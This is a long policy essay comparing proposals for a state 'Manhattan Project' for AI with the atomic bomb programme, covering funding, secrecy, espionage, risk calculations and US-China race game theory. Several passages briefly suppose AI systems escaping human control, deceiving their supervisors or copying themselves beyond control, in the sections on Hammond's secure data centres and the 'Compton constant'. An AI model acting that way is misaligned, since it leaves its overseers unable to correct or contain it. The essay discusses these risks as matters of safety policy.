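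The top recommendation that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made to Congress in November 2024 was a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability". CSIS, a Washington think tank, interprets this in *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* as a call for a centralised effort led by the state and joined by private companies.

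In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright also invoked the Manhattan Project, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which the order described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* argues that the Human Genome Project would have been a more natural model than a race to build a weapon, because the order's stated purpose was faster scientific discovery.

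### What Genesis Mission had done by late 2026

The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and nothing in its first year resembled an attempt to build AGI. The Energy Department now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, which can be misleading.

The department lists the first year's results in *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). It had started 297 research projects across 369 institutions and switched on a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge. One project applies AI to the design, licensing and running of nuclear plants. Another aims to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day. A $293 million call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Companies had promised computing time, access to models and other help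 worth $2.5 billion.

Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft offered about $468 million for work related to the Genesis Mission. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that funding was limiting its impact. In an interview with Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research.

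An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post argues that Washington owned the Manhattan Project, even though companies such as DuPont worked on it, but is more like a tenant of the technology industry in the Genesis Mission. That seems fair as a description of who controls the resources, since Groves could tell his contractors what to build, while Gil depends on what companies choose to lend him and what Congress will pay for.

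### A state project for safety

Samuel Hammond proposed a different use of the precedent in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He thought AGI might be only a few years away and that ordinary rule-making would be too slow. His project would have five functions:

- It would bring the heads of the leading companies together, by compulsion if necessary, to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols.
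- It would build government data centres cut off from outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet.
- It would make the companies collaborate on alignment research, and require them to train and test risky models in those data centres.
- It would let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models.
- It would train models for the government's own use, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

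Hammond sorted research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could freely do low-risk work, which covered nearly all existing products. For medium-risk work, such as a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep the finished model private. They could do the riskiest work only inside the secure government sites. The size of a training run might set the boundaries between tiers at first, but officials would have to lower the thresholds as researchers found more efficient methods.

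Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than any company could yet justify commercially, so that researchers would see dangerous behaviour years before it reached the market. He was not proposing to slow AI development, and he chose the analogy because the wartime scientists had tried to master the bomb rather than delay it. If alignment turned out to be as hard as the pessimists feared, the project might at least produce solid evidence for shutting such work down.

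The plan depended on the government being able to outspend the companies. That looked easy in 2023, when Hammond estimated that training GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million, compared with $24 billion in today's money for the whole Manhattan Project. A government that wanted to stay several years ahead of the market would now have to spend far more. Hammond also acknowledged the risk that the project would itself create the system it was meant to warn about.

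The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* starts from a gloomier scenario, in which the leading AI scientists take the danger seriously only when AGI is months or a few years away. Governments then give dozens of the best researchers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to build an AGI that shares human aims. The post argues that two things this project would need beforehand were missing. Scientists did not agree on what the problem was, so even huge sums would not have drawn many of the best ones to work on it. There was also no rough plan for building an aligned AGI that a large team could develop and scale up, and forty excellent researchers could probably not produce one in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide.

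If that is right, researchers should spend the years before an emergency making the case clearer and narrowing the possible approaches. An emergency budget could then pay for the last stage. The bomb followed roughly this pattern, since most of the physics had been published before Groves had a budget.

### The project's share of GDP in today's money

A national project that took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 2025 would have spent about $122 billion a year (Berg and Ho, 2025). *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, their paper for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run such a project could carry out by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's AI chips. It measures the run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

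Their first estimate uses the peak budget share of the Apollo programme, about $244 billion a year, for three years:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64×10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of spending that goes on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with the chips improving by 30 percent a year. Each dollar buys 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second, and the run lasts 8.64 million seconds, or 100 days. Engineers use 40 percent of the chips' capacity, and the final 2 is the speedup from less precise arithmetic. A second estimate, based on the chipmaker Nvidia's sales trend, came to about 3×10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2×10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could secure it.

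Using the Manhattan Project's share instead of Apollo's halves the first estimate to about 6×10²⁸ FLOP, which is still nearly 3,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Berg and Ho list several reasons a real project might fall short. A war over Taiwan could cut off chip supplies, a sudden surge in demand would raise prices, and very large runs need months of smaller experiments first.

Private spending has since overtaken the precedent. In February 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest around $650 billion that year, up from $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Silicon Canals, a technology news site, later put the midpoint of the four companies' plans at about $725 billion. It also cites the economist Torsten Slok's February estimate that $646 billion was roughly 2 percent of GDP, which would make $725 billion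 about 2.2 percent.

| Spending | Share of one year's US GDP | Equivalent in recent dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year (1944) | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| American bomb programme, whole cost to August 1945 | 0.75% | About $230 billion |
| Four largest technology firms, 2026 plans | About 2.2% | $725 billion |

Relative to the size of the economy, four companies planned to invest about three times as much in a single year as the whole bomb programme cost. The comparison is rough because some of their spending has nothing to do with AI and some takes place outside the United States. Even if only half of it counted, it would be well over twice the wartime peak. By contrast, the $1.2 billion that the White House requested for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office is about one percent of $122 billion.

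### What a state could still add

In 1942 only the government would pay for an atomic bomb because the bomb had no other customers, whereas AI has many. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, most of which private firms developed and the state bought. Nationalising an industry is expensive, and governments have usually stayed ahead militarily without doing so.

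That is a good answer to the claim that a state project must happen, but it does not show that one would be useless. A state could pool resources that the companies now divide among themselves. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation without new money would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five and move progress forward by about a year. There may be more compute to pool, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. But a government that took over that compute would be taking it from the customers and services that now pay for it.

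Security is the stronger argument. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) contends that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. This assertion comes from people who favour government involvement, but many others share the underlying worry. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. A government can vet staff, share secret intelligence and threaten retaliation, and it could provide most of that protection without taking over the research.

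Governments can also pay for work that has no commercial value. A company has little reason to train a model to be deceptive so that researchers can study it, and may be unwilling to accept the liability. This part of Hammond's plan still applies despite the rise in private spending, because it needs secure buildings and legal authority more than the world's largest data centre. Poneman (2024), a former deputy energy secretary, argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the analogy breaks down quickly, but that the Manhattan Project's institutions could help with some of the problems AI raises. Those institutions still exist, having passed to the Atomic Energy Commission and eventually to the Energy Department.

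### Why money worked in 1942

The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina set out the main differences between the two cases in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019). They argued that the hard science was finished before the project began, that the technical problem was narrow and well defined, that refugees from Europe had given America an unusual concentration of experts, that the funding was unprecedented, and that fear of a German bomb gave everyone the same urgent purpose.

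Two of these differences have weakened since 2019. One was that no AI project was anywhere near the Manhattan Project in funding, which is no longer true of the industry. The other was that worries about AI had not reached the scale of the fear of Nazism. Many people would still agree with that, but the heads of several leading AI companies have now asked for a slowdown.

Their claim about the science needs some qualification, because Ord's history includes several basic discoveries that came late or nearly went wrong. The Americans worked for two years without realising that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British told them. German and British scientists both measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a material for reactors. Chemists did not isolate plutonium until 1941. But most of these were errors about quantities, which a careful experiment could settle.

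A commenter on the forum post reduces the uranium bomb to two unknown numbers: how much uranium-235 it needed and how fast a plant could separate it. The waiting time is then

T = M / r

where M is the mass needed for one bomb and r is the mass separated each month. The first bomb contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235, and by the end of the war the plants were producing enough for one every two months, or about 26 kilograms a month. Scientists' early estimates of M varied enormously. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put it at 13 tons even with a reflector around the uranium, which would have taken those same plants more than forty years. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, guessed a pound or two. Once experiments had settled M, more money meant more plants, a higher r and an earlier bomb.

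Alignment has no agreed equivalent of M or r. Nobody knows how much research would be enough, or how to tell whether last month's research brought the goal closer. The lack of a measure also makes it less useful to run several approaches at once. Groves's managers could compare the output of two separation plants and shift money to the better one. A government could fund five approaches to alignment, but its officials would have little basis for choosing which to expand.

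The project's end point was just as clear. Engineers exploded the first plutonium device in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and everyone there knew it worked. The engineers trusted the simpler uranium design so much that they did not test it before Hiroshima. No existing test can show as conclusively whether an AI model is safe.

This is less of a problem for a project to build AGI. Martin and Halina note that experts disagree about what would count as general intelligence, but they can still see whether a model writes better software than last year's. Developers have also got very far without a theory of intelligence, although in 2019 the lack of one looked like a serious obstacle to a crash programme. The historical case for concentrated funding therefore applies reasonably well to capability, which private investors already fund, but poorly to safety, where more public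 money would be welcome.

Hammond defends the analogy as imperfect but useful, because people learn about powerful systems by building and testing them. This argument has some merit, since many safety problems became concrete only after researchers had capable models to study. But it supports funding large experiments, not expecting them to produce a solution by a certain date.

### Secrecy, accountability and leaks

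Wellerstein objects to how the project was run. Secrecy affected all of its work, kept Congress from questioning the cost, and hid a change of purpose. Scientists had begun the work because they feared a German bomb, and they saw their own as a deterrent. As the money and effort mounted, officials came to assume that they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people decided policy. A group of scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion near the end, without success. The United States ended the war with no coherent domestic or international policy on atomic energy.

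Martin and Halina find only one real likeness between the Manhattan Project and AI, which is that researchers may have little say over how governments use what they build. The Manhattan Project built the bomb but failed to manage the consequences, although some of its scientists had foreseen the arms race. A state AI project would probably make this problem worse, because classification would limit what researchers could tell the public.

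Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only for an existential threat comparable to the feared Nazi bomb. Advocates can reply that AI meets this condition. Hammond argues nearly this, conceding that calls for "a Manhattan Project for X" are a cliché but calling transformative AI the rare exception. But meeting the condition would not remove the defects Wellerstein describes. Anyone who proposes a state project still has to explain who outside it could inspect its work and stop it.

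In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the American government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She does find the comparison useful for showing how much can depend on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Moving AI development into a state project would give that power to the government but would not necessarily divide it among more people.

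Secrecy did not keep research on the bomb from Soviet spies. In September 1941 they obtained a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb, about two months after the report was completed. By March 1943, roughly two years after American chemists isolated plutonium, they had learned that reactors could make it for a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, later handed over detailed designs of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building its own bomb.

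Attempts at secrecy could give information away. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists had vanished from the journals, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. After the war the US government published an official account of the project, then cut a sentence about a problem in reactors when it issued the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realized that the missing sentence must be important.

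*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes the Manhattan Project's failure to stop Soviet spies to several weaknesses. Multiple agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, the project needed scarce talent too badly to be selective, and its leaders cared more about avoiding oversight at home than about stopping espionage. Wellerstein writes that secrecy kept the project hidden from Congress and the American public but not from Stalin.

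Ord infers from the timing of the Manhattan Project's leaks that even an AI developer with security as good as that of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. That is a problem for any plan to build the most powerful systems first and use the lead to make them safe, because rivals would be close behind and the leader would feel unable to pause. Ord therefore concludes that safety research has to go on alongside capabilities research.

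The lag before a rival catches up may be shorter for AI than it was for the bomb. After receiving Fuchs's documents, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it did not test a bomb until 1949. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and would need only the chips to run it. On the other hand, Ord grants that the Soviet spies had unusual advantages, including a supply of sympathisers in Western universities. A state AI project might therefore prevent theft better than Los Alamos did, but its advocates cannot assume that it would, since the Manhattan Project is the main example of a state project failing to do so.

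### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an atomic explosion would create temperatures higher than any seen before on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took this seriously enough to cross the country by train and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

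The physicists had to compare two rates. A burning region spreads only if fusion releases energy faster than the region loses it as radiation. A report that Teller and two colleagues wrote in 1946 defined a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

If this factor stays above 1 at every temperature a bomb can reach, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report made a deliberately pessimistic assumption based on their size, and the factor still stayed above 1.

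That calculation came after Trinity. Before the test, the physicists relied on similar reasoning by Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos and judged the chance of ignition very low. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton and Oppenheimer concluded in 1942 that further experiments were necessary. The project exploded its bombs without those experiments, and scientists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates only in the 1950s. They found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than Teller had assumed. The 1946 report ended by stating that its argument lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation and recommending more work.

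Accounts of the odds are less reliable than the physics. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure from the same interview as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives it as three in a hundred thousand and calls the story apocryphal. The highest figure is ninety times the lowest. Bethe told Horgan that it had never occurred to him that the test would set the air on fire.

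Ord gives the scientists credit for checking, since another team might have dismissed Teller's concern, but he is less happy with the conditions they worked under. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. A handful of scientists from one country decided for everyone alive. The same community later got a calculation badly wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, designers assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would stay inert, but it reacted, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted.

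Some AI researchers want an equivalent check. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. It estimates this probability by modelling how often weaker systems succeed in supervising stronger ones. A single estimate would not be enough, because developers will train and release dangerous systems many times. If each occasion carries an independent risk p, the chance of still being in control after n of them is

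(1 − p)ⁿ

With a risk of one percent each time, that chance falls to about 37 percent after a hundred occasions.

The bomb's physicists knew the forces involved and could show that even a pessimistic assumption left a margin of safety. Anyone calculating p, by contrast, has to extrapolate from how weaker models behave to how stronger ones will, and no known law guarantees that the pattern will hold. The estimate may also be least accurate for a system that can deceive its supervisors.

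AI developers could still copy the practice of checking for a catastrophe before the decisive test. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same level of access as employees, which could provide the review that wartime secrecy prevented. Developers would also need an agreed level of risk above which development stops, chosen before anyone knows the result.

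## Races against rivals who were not racing: the German bomb and the missile gap

The scientists of the Manhattan Project accepted its dangers mainly because they thought Germany might build an atomic bomb first. Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, before the Americans had spent one percent of what their bomb would cost. Fifteen years later, American officials wrongly believed that another dictatorship, the Soviet Union, was ahead of them in long-range missiles. Opponents of a race to superintelligence cite both mistakes as a warning about China.

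### Szilard, Einstein and the German programme

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. He feared what Germany might do with the idea, so he patented it and had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret. After the discovery of fission, he asked physicists in America and France not to publish work relevant to a bomb. The French published anyway, and within days of their April 1939 paper, German physicists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

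In a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, Katja Grace examined this campaign as a possible precedent for acting early against a dangerous technology. She found that Szilard had limited success in persuading his colleagues. His best result probably came in 1940, when Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce.

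The same fear led Szilard to ask for an American programme. In July 1939 he and fellow physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who told them he had not thought of a chain reaction. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. It warned that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. Roosevelt heard the letter read aloud in October and appointed a committee, which authorised $6,000 for experiments.

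The letter therefore led to the Manhattan Project only slowly and indirectly. A stronger push came from Britain, where Frisch and Peierls had estimated that a bomb needed very little uranium. In their 1940 memorandum, which *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes, they doubted that Britain could use a weapon that would kill so many civilians, but they thought Germany might be developing one. They argued that no shelter would protect people from it, so the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar weapon".

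This was a reasonable judgement in 1940. Germans had discovered fission, the German army had a uranium project, and the Allies had worrying evidence about heavy water, according to The New York Review of Books. In June 1942, however, the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of materials and workers. By Speer's account, Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would stop before burning the atmosphere. German physicists spent the rest of the war on small reactor experiments.

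Historians still argue about what those physicists wanted. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) describes disputes over whether they aimed at a weapon at all, whether they tried to thwart one, and whether Heisenberg understood how a bomb works. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) credits them with quietly playing down the bomb to keep it from Hitler. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) calls this a self-serving story that the physicists came up with after Hiroshima. Ten of them were in British custody at Farm Hall, a country house, when they heard about the bombing, and the news astounded them because they had believed they were far ahead. Their surprise makes deliberate restraint less likely. It also means that both sides misjudged the race, since the Americans had no competitor and the Germans did not know that anyone was overtaking them.

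### Why the fear of a German bomb lasted

British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept the reports that reached them. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that fear of a German bomb was fading that year as the war turned against Germany, and that many Manhattan Project scientists had begun to worry about the post-war world instead. Firm evidence came in November 1944, when an American intelligence team captured German research papers in Strasbourg.

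Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had doubted for some time that he should be there, because the Americans were taking so long that he thought the Germans could hardly be close to a bomb. In an interview in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he explains that he stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. In March 1944 he heard General Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. He resigned late that year when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

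In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They admitted that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he told people he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The reason Joseph Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. None of these reasons depended on whether Germany was building a bomb.

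Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing". The Army had denied him clearance in 1940, so his only role was to sign letters. He could not have known in 1939 that Germany would fail. The project's leaders are easier to fault, because they had not decided in advance what evidence about Germany would be a reason to stop.

### The missile gap

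In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. On 7 November the Gaither Report, a secret study by a committee of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s.

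By late 1961 satellite photographs had disproved these forecasts. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled that the new count was four Soviet missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. But the official estimate of September 1961, since declassified, gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers.

Bad information explains part of the delay. American spy planes had photographed only a fraction of the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The rest of the delay was institutional. Army and Navy analysts doubted the gap but had little influence. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. The government then classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret, so few of the people who had relied on the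 old numbers could see it.

Ellsberg had worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, and he had not joined its pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 he was struck most by evidence that the Soviets were probably not preparing a surprise attack, since they could have built many more missiles after their first test but had not. He later wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he and his colleagues had made "our country and the world less safe". Despite the 1961 evidence, the United States deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, and the Soviet Union then built a large force of its own.

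### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Opponents of an AI race conclude from this history that a government can create the rival it fears. If it wrongly believes that another state is racing and starts racing itself, the other state may notice and join in. The American bomb project had this effect on the Soviet Union, whose spies and scientists detected it early. A similar mistake had worse results after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

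In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern also questions the value of winning. The United States could probably beat China to AGI, since only the United States is racing. But if China were only a year or two behind, the United States would have to stop it somehow or let it catch up.

People chose these examples because they were mistakes, so they are not a fair sample. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In 1949 it thought the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

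Waiting for certainty about a rival can be fatal. If Germany had pressed on with its bomb in 1942, Britain and America might have started too late had they waited for proof. *The Free World Must Prevail* applies this reasoning to China, which Aschenbrenner thinks could become competitive once its leaders recognize the importance of AGI. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) quotes at length, argues that nuclear deterrence offers no way out of the race. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence may be the same act as "firing" it, and a rival would then be too late to respond with its own.

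This is a good argument for starting research before the evidence is complete, and for spending heavily on finding out what the rival is doing. Signs of a secret sprint would include leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing and large computing centres with no known customers. It is a much weaker argument for carrying on after the evidence has changed, as the Americans did in 1944 and 1961. The uncertainty could also last a long time. Kreps, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when neither side can tell how close the other is.

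### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing would be self-defeating even if the rival really were racing. They accept the two assumptions behind the case for a race and examine what else those assumptions imply. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this.

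A state that wanted to win the race to advanced AI would have to get past three dangers. The first is war. An advantage would be decisive only if it could overcome a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate, so China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. The second is loss of control. A lead would be decisive only if capabilities grew so fast that others could not keep up, and systems that improve that quickly are the hardest to control. The third is that even a successful project would put whoever ran it in a position to overpower Congress and the courts, because a system stronger than foreign armies would also be stronger than any domestic institution.

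Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. A government that thinks domination by China is as bad as extinction will go ahead. But the 20 percent depends on what China expects the United States to do and on how well each country can monitor the other. If an agreement brought it below 10 percent, the same government would do better to hold back.

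They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. This makes perfect verification unnecessary. Two of the payoffs in their table seem to have changed places, since as printed a state would do best to cooperate whatever the other did. With those two swapped, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its victim 0. If q is the chance that the rival cooperates, cooperation pays when

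10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed one ninth, or about 11 percent. The figure is so low because they set mutual cooperation ten times higher than mutual racing, and someone who fears the race less would need more assurance.

Given the history above, the weakest assumption is that states are well informed. American leaders did not know in 1943 or 1958 that their rivals were holding back, and a state cannot respond to restraint it doesn't know about. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to recognise because it would need enormous data centres with no ordinary civilian use. That was more plausible when they were imagining a separate state project, but companies now build data centres on that scale for paying customers, and such a data centre could also be used to train a superintelligence.

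### A race game with numbers

A simple game shows how the choice of whether to race depends on the danger. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0.6. Winning a race is worth 1 and losing it 0, so an even race is worth 0.5 on average. A catastrophe subtracts 2 from each side's payoff, whoever causes it. The payoffs and the two levels of danger are illustrative.

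| What a state and its rival do | Low danger: 5% with one racer, 10% with two | High danger: 20% with one racer, 30% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It races alone | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−2) = −0.1 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 |
| Both race | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.25 |

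When the danger is low, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 0.85 instead of 0.6, and if the rival races, it yields 0.25 instead of −0.1. Both states therefore race and get 0.25, although both would have preferred the 0.6 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

When the danger is high, a state whose rival holds back should hold back too, since 0.6 beats 0.4. If the rival races, it should still race, since −0.25 beats −0.4. This is a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is a mutual race. The change comes where racing alone is worth exactly 0.6:

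(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 0.6

This gives a probability of catastrophe p of about 13 percent with one racer.

In the stag hunt each state has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. If that chance is q, restraint in the high-danger case is better when

0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) > 0.4q − 0.25(1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 43 percent. Two states that would both prefer restraint will still race if each puts the other's chance of restraint at 30 percent. They then get −0.25 each instead of 0.6, purely because of what they believed.

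The game above can account for Ash's worry about losing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar model and points out that the harm from losing does not affect whether the game is a stag hunt, because a state cannot lose if its rival holds back. The harm does affect how much trust a state needs. If losing were worth −1 instead of 0, the required q would rise from 43 to 75 percent. People who fear a Chinese victory are therefore right to demand better verification, but their fear does not show that an agreement would be unstable.

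Fuller models turn on the same quantities. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, find that two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In the model, two countries race to build AGI, and both suffer the same harm if either is hasty. If a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating a hasty one, each country does better by being hasty, whatever the other does, as long as the harm is less than 30% of the difference between the rewards for finishing first and second. In a version with many rounds, cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

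Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, reaches a more pessimistic result. In his one-shot game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeated play, the option of striking first and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

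In a November 2026 Just Security analysis, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly concluded that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Babic and Wong (2026) likewise see a stag hunt, in which part of the prize is avoiding mistakes such as overestimating the threat from the other side. Their view is more compatible with Root's than it appears, because Root's model moves towards cooperation once it includes shared catastrophe. But a stag hunt makes restraint rational only for a state that expects restraint in return. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states this condition explicitly and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to meet it.

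### Whether China is racing

China is certainly developing advanced AI, and its companies release many of their models openly. The Allies, by contrast, were unsure what bomb program, if any, Germany had. It is unclear whether the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, has no doubt that the two superpowers are in a race, and calls it barely controlled. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China’s Fast Follower* includes earlier evidence of Chinese ambition, from a 2024 account by a visitor to Beijing. Investors and technologists there told him they were confident that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and he reported national plans to build data centres and produce chips. Such plans would suit a race for superintelligence, but a government that saw AI as an ordinary strategic industry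 would make them too.

However, Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. Chinese authorities warned in a September 2025 safety framework that AI might copy itself beyond human control, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai had tested 18 models for severe risks that summer. By September 2026, catastrophic risk topped the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Lonergan confirms in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that AI was among the topics of Xi's visit to the White House that month.

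Concern about safety does not prove that a government is holding back. Aschenbrenner argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see the value of building it first. Still, none of this public evidence reveals a Chinese state project to build superintelligence. The evidence is at least as consistent with a country that wants to stay close to the leader as with one racing to overtake it.

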